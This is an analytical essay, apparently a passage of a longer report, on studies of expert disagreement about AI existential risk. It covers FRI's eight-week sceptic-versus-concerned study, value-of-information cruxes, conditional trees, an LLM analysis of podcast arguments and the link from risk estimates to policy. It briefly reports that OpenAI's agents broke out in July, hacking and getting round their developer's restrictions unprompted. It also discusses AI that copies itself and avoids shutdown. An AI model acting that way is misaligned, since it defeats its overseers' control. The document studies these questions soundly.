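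Expectations make this problem worse because outsiders cannot easily check them. Anthropic redacted forecasts for future models, among other evidence, from METR's study. In November the company did declare that it had met the threshold, though news of rapid progress may also have appealed to investors. A company that wanted to avoid such a declaration could forecast slower progress, and outsiders would lack the evidence to contradict it.

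A government could keep the trigger but give control of it to an outside body, which would see the forecasts and decide when a company had met the threshold. Development would then stop unless the company made an adequate safety case. If the rule covered every domestic frontier developer, a company could no longer use a careless domestic rival as an excuse to continue, though it might still use a foreign one. Anthropic has said it will produce a framework on the pace of development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

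Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risk of losing control depends partly on whether developers are willing, or required, to hold a model back "when something looks wrong". Critics could show that something looks wrong more easily than they could show a better-than-even chance of danger, so this standard would stop more models than Country B does. But development would still continue whenever nothing looked wrong, and in the earlier example half of the dangerous models pass the weak test.

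## What studies of expert disagreement have measured

Two people can watch the same model pass the same test and disagree about whether anything looks wrong. To find out why, a few researchers have studied the people who disagree. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies forecasting and how to improve it, ran one of the most intensive of these studies in April and May 2023.

The study followed a 2022 FRI tournament in which the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median "superforecaster", someone with an excellent record of predicting events, gave 0.38%. Neither group persuaded the other. Some readers, including Scott Alexander, suspected that many participants had barely encountered the arguments before, so FRI brought a smaller group together for much longer.

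### Eight weeks of argument

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (March 2024; journal version in *Risk Analysis*, 2025), reports a study of 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people who were concerned about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, recommended many of the concerned participants. For eight weeks the two groups read background material, argued on a forum and held video calls in pairs, in which each person had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the study and the median concerned participant 31.

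Everyone estimated the chance that AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100. The term covered extinction and any collapse that kept either the population below one million or the economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years.

| Median estimate | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |

The final estimates still differed by a factor of more than 160, and the debate caused little of the change in them. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three attributed this to how governments and the public had begun to respond to AI that spring, just after OpenAI released GPT-4.

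Each side could describe the other's best arguments about as well as the other side did, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap. But FRI chose these people because they disagreed, so the size of the gap is weak evidence of how divided experts are in general.

The two groups also reasoned differently. Many sceptics thought of extinction as the end of a long chain of events. If four things must all go wrong and each has a 30% chance of doing so, the risk is about 0.8%. Many concerned participants thought of survival as the end of such a chain. If three things must all go right and each has a 60% chance of doing so, the risk is about 78%. Both calculations treat the steps as independent, which they probably aren't, and neither establishes whether extinction or survival should be modelled as the outcome that needs every step.

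An exchange between readers commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary resembles the dispute about the burden of proof. One suggested that concerned people rely on long arguments because they predict a break with history and have to explain it, while a sceptic can point to the past. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that the failure of the argument for concern to persuade people with good forecasting records is strong evidence against it.

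### How much an answer is worth

The participants' main task was to find questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their estimates of the risk. They and FRI's staff thought of about 250, and FRI collected forecasts on 37 of them. Rosenberg and colleagues ranked the questions by value of information, which is how much a person expects the answer to change their belief.

Their example is Alice, who puts the risk of catastrophe at 20%. The first row below is theirs and the others are invented for comparison:

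| Question | Chance of "yes" | Risk if "yes" | Risk if "no" | Share of uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will AI try to copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030? | 35% | 28% | 15.7% | 2.1% |
| Will a rare and shocking event happen? | 0.1% | 90% | 19.9% | 0.2% |
| Will something she considers irrelevant happen? | 80% | 20% | 20% | 0% |
| Will AI in fact cause a catastrophe? | 20% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

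The shocking event would change Alice's mind far more than the first event would, but she thinks it almost certainly won't happen, so she expects to learn little from waiting to see whether it does.

The last column comes from comparing her old estimate, p, with her new one, q. The size of a change is

q × ln(q/p) + (1 − q) × ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

For the first question, this is 0.0184 if the answer is "yes" and 0.0061 if it is "no". The average is 0.0104, weighted by the 35% chance of "yes" and the 65% chance of "no". Learning for certain whether a catastrophe will happen would score 0.500, so the answer to this question would remove about 2.1% of her uncertainty on average.

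### What would change people's minds

The most informative question for the sceptics was whether superforecasters as a group would come to think the risk was at least 5%. The most informative question with a 2030 deadline for the concerned participants was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their estimates. The median sceptic would not have changed their estimate if the alignment researchers changed theirs. Participants probably meant that they trusted certain people's reasoning, and that anything that changed those people's minds would likely change their own, not that they would copy their peers.

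Apart from this interest in their own side's experts, the two groups' top five questions did not overlap. The sceptics wanted to know whether anyone would develop technology capable of killing everyone, and whether AI would swing an election on its own. The concerned participants wanted to know about progress in alignment and about war between major powers. Some often-debated questions had no value for the median member of either group, including whether American economic growth would average 4% and whether the US government would require testing before deployment.

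The best shared crux was whether METR, or a similar evaluator, would conclude by 2030 that AI could make workable plans to copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down outside the laboratory. One typical pair, whom the study calls Blake and Yael, shows what it would do:

| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before anyone knows | 0.2% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
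| If the answer is "yes" | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| If the answer is "no" | 0.2% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

Their combined forecast gives "yes" a 22% chance, so they should expect a gap of about 21.7 points afterwards (0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2), which is one point, or about 5%, smaller than before. They would move closer only if several years passed without the dangerous abilities appearing, which would reassure Yael, but a gap of 19.2 points would remain.

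All these numbers depend on people knowing how they would react to events that haven't happened. Participants twice estimated what the risk of existential catastrophe would be after two AI disasters in a row, the second worse than the first. The median concerned participant's estimate was 37% after about ten minutes' thought and 17% after about an hour's.

### Agreement over a thousand years

The groups agreed much more when FRI asked about a wider range of AI-caused outcomes over a longer period. These were extinction, a halving of the population, and average well-being below 4 out of 10.

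| When one of these outcomes happens | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| At any time before 3023 | 30% | 40% |

Each figure is a separate median, so the columns don't add up exactly. Widening the range of outcomes closes much of the gap between the groups. Their estimates of these outcomes before 2100 differ by a factor of less than five, compared with more than 160 for existential catastrophe. Extending the period to a thousand years closes most of the remaining gap.

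Sceptics and concerned participants both gave about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people at the thinking involved in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. Sceptics expected people to remain necessary for some important tasks, robots to improve more slowly than software, and societies to choose not to deploy some systems.

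People who give similar total probabilities can still favour different policies. Someone who expects the danger after 2200 can reasonably leave most of the precautions to people who will know more. On a person-affecting view, most of the sceptics' 30% carries little weight in today's decisions, because the harm would fall on people who have not been born. Nobody has shown any skill at forecasting a thousand years ahead, and most of the evidence about good forecasters comes from predictions of geopolitical events less than two years away.

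### The forecasts that have come due

Most of the questions run until 2030, but one already seems settled. The question was whether AI would be responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture, one of the unsolved problems on David Hilbert's list, or one of the unsolved Millennium Prize problems. In November 2026 the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, which is on both lists, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. A panel of researchers will decide the answer, but it is hard to see how they could answer "no".

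The median sceptic had given this a 20% chance and the median concerned participant 10%, so the sceptics expected more from AI on this question. The question was also nearly useless as a crux, because the median sceptic didn't expect the answer to change their risk estimate, and the median concerned participant expected a "yes" to leave theirs at about 20%.

Another question was whether a developer would try to disable an AI system that had cost at least $10 million after the system sought power. The concerned group's median forecast was 30% and the sceptics' was 5%. July's breakout at OpenAI comes close to settling the question. Qualifying behaviour includes hacking and getting round the developer's restrictions without being told to, and OpenAI's agents did both. It is unclear whether the company's response, which included pausing its model training, counts as disabling the system.

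The breakout is also relevant to the best shared crux, but that question resolves "yes" only if an evaluator concludes that AI has all three abilities. The condition in the question about mandatory testing has not been met so far, since Executive Order 14409 disclaims any mandatory licensing or clearance. The median answer to that question was 80% in the concerned group and 10% among the sceptics.

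A September 2025 follow-up to the 2022 tournament found that both experts and superforecasters had badly underestimated short-term AI progress, according to You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. The superforecasters had given only a 9.7% chance to benchmark results that later occurred. They had expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the experts had expected it in 2030, but systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached the gold-medal standard in 2025.

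These misses show that people forecast capabilities poorly, but not that anyone changed their mind about catastrophe. The sceptics' own answers imply that they shouldn't change theirs much, because their median estimate was the same whether or not AI learned to write 10,000 lines of bug-free code reliably. This is odd, since their low estimates rest partly on expecting AI to progress slowly. They may change their minds more than they predicted. Concerned participants often said that particular policies would hardly affect their estimates, but several later lowered them because governments had started paying attention. Asking the same 22 people again would show how much three years of surprises have changed their estimates.

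### Better questions from interviews

McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, looked for more informative questions by interviewing 21 experts and three superforecasters. Each person first estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100. They then named an event, often one that could happen by 2030, that they thought was at least 10% likely and would shift their estimate substantially. Assuming that event had happened, they named a later one that would shift the estimate again, and so on. The result is a "conditional tree", a diagram of events with a new risk estimate at each branch.

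The interviews produced 75 questions, which eight superforecasters rated. FRI compared 13 of these with ten of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting websites. Nine of the 13 were more informative than all ten popular ones. Among questions with a 2030 deadline, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones.

The best question from the interviews removed 6.3% of a rater's uncertainty on average, compared with only 0.28% for the best popular question. The sample was tiny, and most of the raters were sceptical about extinction. The raters favoured questions about concrete harm, while the experts also cared about whether alignment had succeeded.

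The best question overall was whether AI would cause deaths on a large scale and the response would be ineffective. This is a problem for anyone who wants a warning sign to trigger a halt, because the sign that would most persuade sceptics would come after a disaster. The best question for 2030 was whether AI systems in some country would do serious administrative harm, for example by freezing assets that affect 1% of the population for more than a year or by keeping 5% of adults from voting in a national election.

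### Where arguments on a podcast diverge

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to analyse what people had already said in public, so it did not need their cooperation, as FRI had. It drew on nearly all of the first 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, a series of long interviews that began in 2018 and often covers AI.

Two models, DeepSeek and Claude, separately broke each guest's argument into a conclusion and its premises, and a third, GPT-4.1, produced the final version. The models sorted the premises into current facts, forecasts, causal claims, values and definitions. They then compared every optimistic argument about existential risk with every pessimistic one by a different speaker, and looked for premises that could not both be true.

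One comparison is between the AI pioneer Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. LeCun thinks that powerful AI will arrive gradually and that good AI systems will block bad ones, much as a filter blocks spam. Yampolskiy thinks that nobody can guarantee the safety of a system that rewrites itself, and that there would be no second chance. The models found seven disagreements between them. Four would disappear if the two men settled a fifth, about whether AI would develop slowly enough for safety work to keep up. Koçak and colleagues call a disagreement that doesn't depend on another one a "root".

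A simple count of root disagreements would be misleading, because people state many more facts than forecasts and so have more chances to clash over facts. The study therefore compares each type's share of the root disagreements with its share of the premises:

| Type of premise | Share of premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causal claims | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
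| Current facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |

Definitions make up the small remainder. Forecasts cause more than twice as many root disagreements as their share of the premises would predict, while values cause about a third fewer than their share would predict.

The method can find disagreements about values. In the podcast's debate about AI companions, about a third of the disagreements were about values, compared with a quarter of the premises. That difference is within the margin of error, but the share of disagreements about values was still three times as high as in the debate about existential risk.

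Two people checked 200 of the extracted arguments. They found nothing invented, and both accepted 196 without reservation. This is good evidence that the models extracted the arguments accurately. The check did not cover the later steps, in which the models identified clashes between premises, classified each clash by type and identified which clashes were roots. These steps can be difficult. "AI is moving too fast", for instance, could be a forecast about accidents or a judgement about how much risk is acceptable.

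The sample is also limited because one host chose all the guests, many of whom work in technology. The guests were answering his questions, not responding to each other's arguments. The comparisons can pair an interview from 2018 with one from 2026, so some disagreements over forecasts may only reflect what people knew at the time.

### From a risk estimate to a policy

Koçak and colleagues conclude that disagreements about existential risk are mostly about causes and forecasts rather than morals. They give two answers to the objection that people often leave their values unstated. First, the models also inferred unstated premises, including 42.5% of all the value premises in the study. Second, FRI's participants, who had eight weeks to make their values explicit, seemed to disagree about the same kinds of thing.

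Both answers support a conclusion about how people estimate the risk, but neither shows that values matter little to policy. LeCun and Yampolskiy both regard extinction as unacceptable, so the models' results showed no clash of values between them. They might still disagree about how much risk a cure for cancer would justify, or who should decide. FRI's study did not test values. Its main question was only about the probability of the risk, so the answers don't show what probability participants would accept.

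A policy depends on both the estimate and the most risk a person will accept. The table applies three invented limits to FRI's final medians, for a policy that would remove the whole risk:

| Most risk the person accepts | Sceptic (0.12%) | Concerned participant (20%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | Restrain AI | Restrain AI |
| 1% | Continue | Restrain AI |
| 30% | Continue | Continue |

The two disagree about policy only in the middle row. The other rows are also plausible, since in Bostrom's models values alone can move the acceptable risk from under 1% to over 90%. One of FRI's sceptics thought the response should be the same whether the chance of AI killing 60% of humanity was 1% or 25%, because both were "too damn high". The eight-week debate was therefore not a policy crux for that person.

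Whether a fact is worth finding out also depends on a person's values. Suppose Alice thinks that waiting would lose 25% of the value of a good outcome. At a risk of 20%, she would go ahead. If she learned that AI had tried to copy itself and avoid shutdown, her estimate of the risk would rise to 28% and she would wait, which would be better by 0.03, counting a good outcome as 1. She gives that finding a 35% chance, so the expected value of learning the answer is about 0.01. If she thought waiting would lose 30%, the answer would change her belief just as much, but it would be worth nothing to her decision because she would go ahead either way.

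FRI asked about one relevant policy, an enforced international pause of at least six months by 2030. The median concerned participant gave it a 5% chance and put the risk of catastrophe at 9% if it happened and about 22% if it did not. The sceptics' median barely moved, from 0.10% to 0.09%. Rosenberg and colleagues warn that most participants were estimating how dangerous a world with such a pause would be, not what the pause itself would achieve. The 13-percentage-point difference among concerned participants therefore does not show how much a pause would cut the risk, since governments that could agree on one would probably be handling AI better in other ways too.

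One pair in the podcast study illustrates how disagreements about policy can depend on values. Sam Altman and the investor Ray Dalio agree that AI will eliminate jobs, but Dalio thinks this calls for an emergency plan and Altman doesn't. Two of their four root disagreements are about values, including whether a change that benefits people on average still justifies urgent action. This is only one pair, and values made up just 6.7% of the root disagreements in the whole debate about jobs, so the example doesn't establish a general pattern.

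Surveys could directly measure the link between people's views on risk and their views on policy, but only if the same people answered questions about both. The 2023 survey of AI researchers measured how many of them fear a catastrophe, and the Future of Life Institute's poll measured how many Americans want a prohibition. Neither result shows whether the people who want a prohibition are the ones who think a catastrophe is likely.

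Suppose a survey found that 70% of people who put the risk at 20% supported a pause, compared with 40% of those who put it at 1%. Beliefs about risk could explain at most that 30-point difference, since the two groups might also differ in other ways. Among people with the higher estimate, 30% would still oppose a pause. To find out why, the survey would also have to ask whether they thought a pause could hold, whom they expected to gain power from it, and how much risk they would accept for the benefits of AI.
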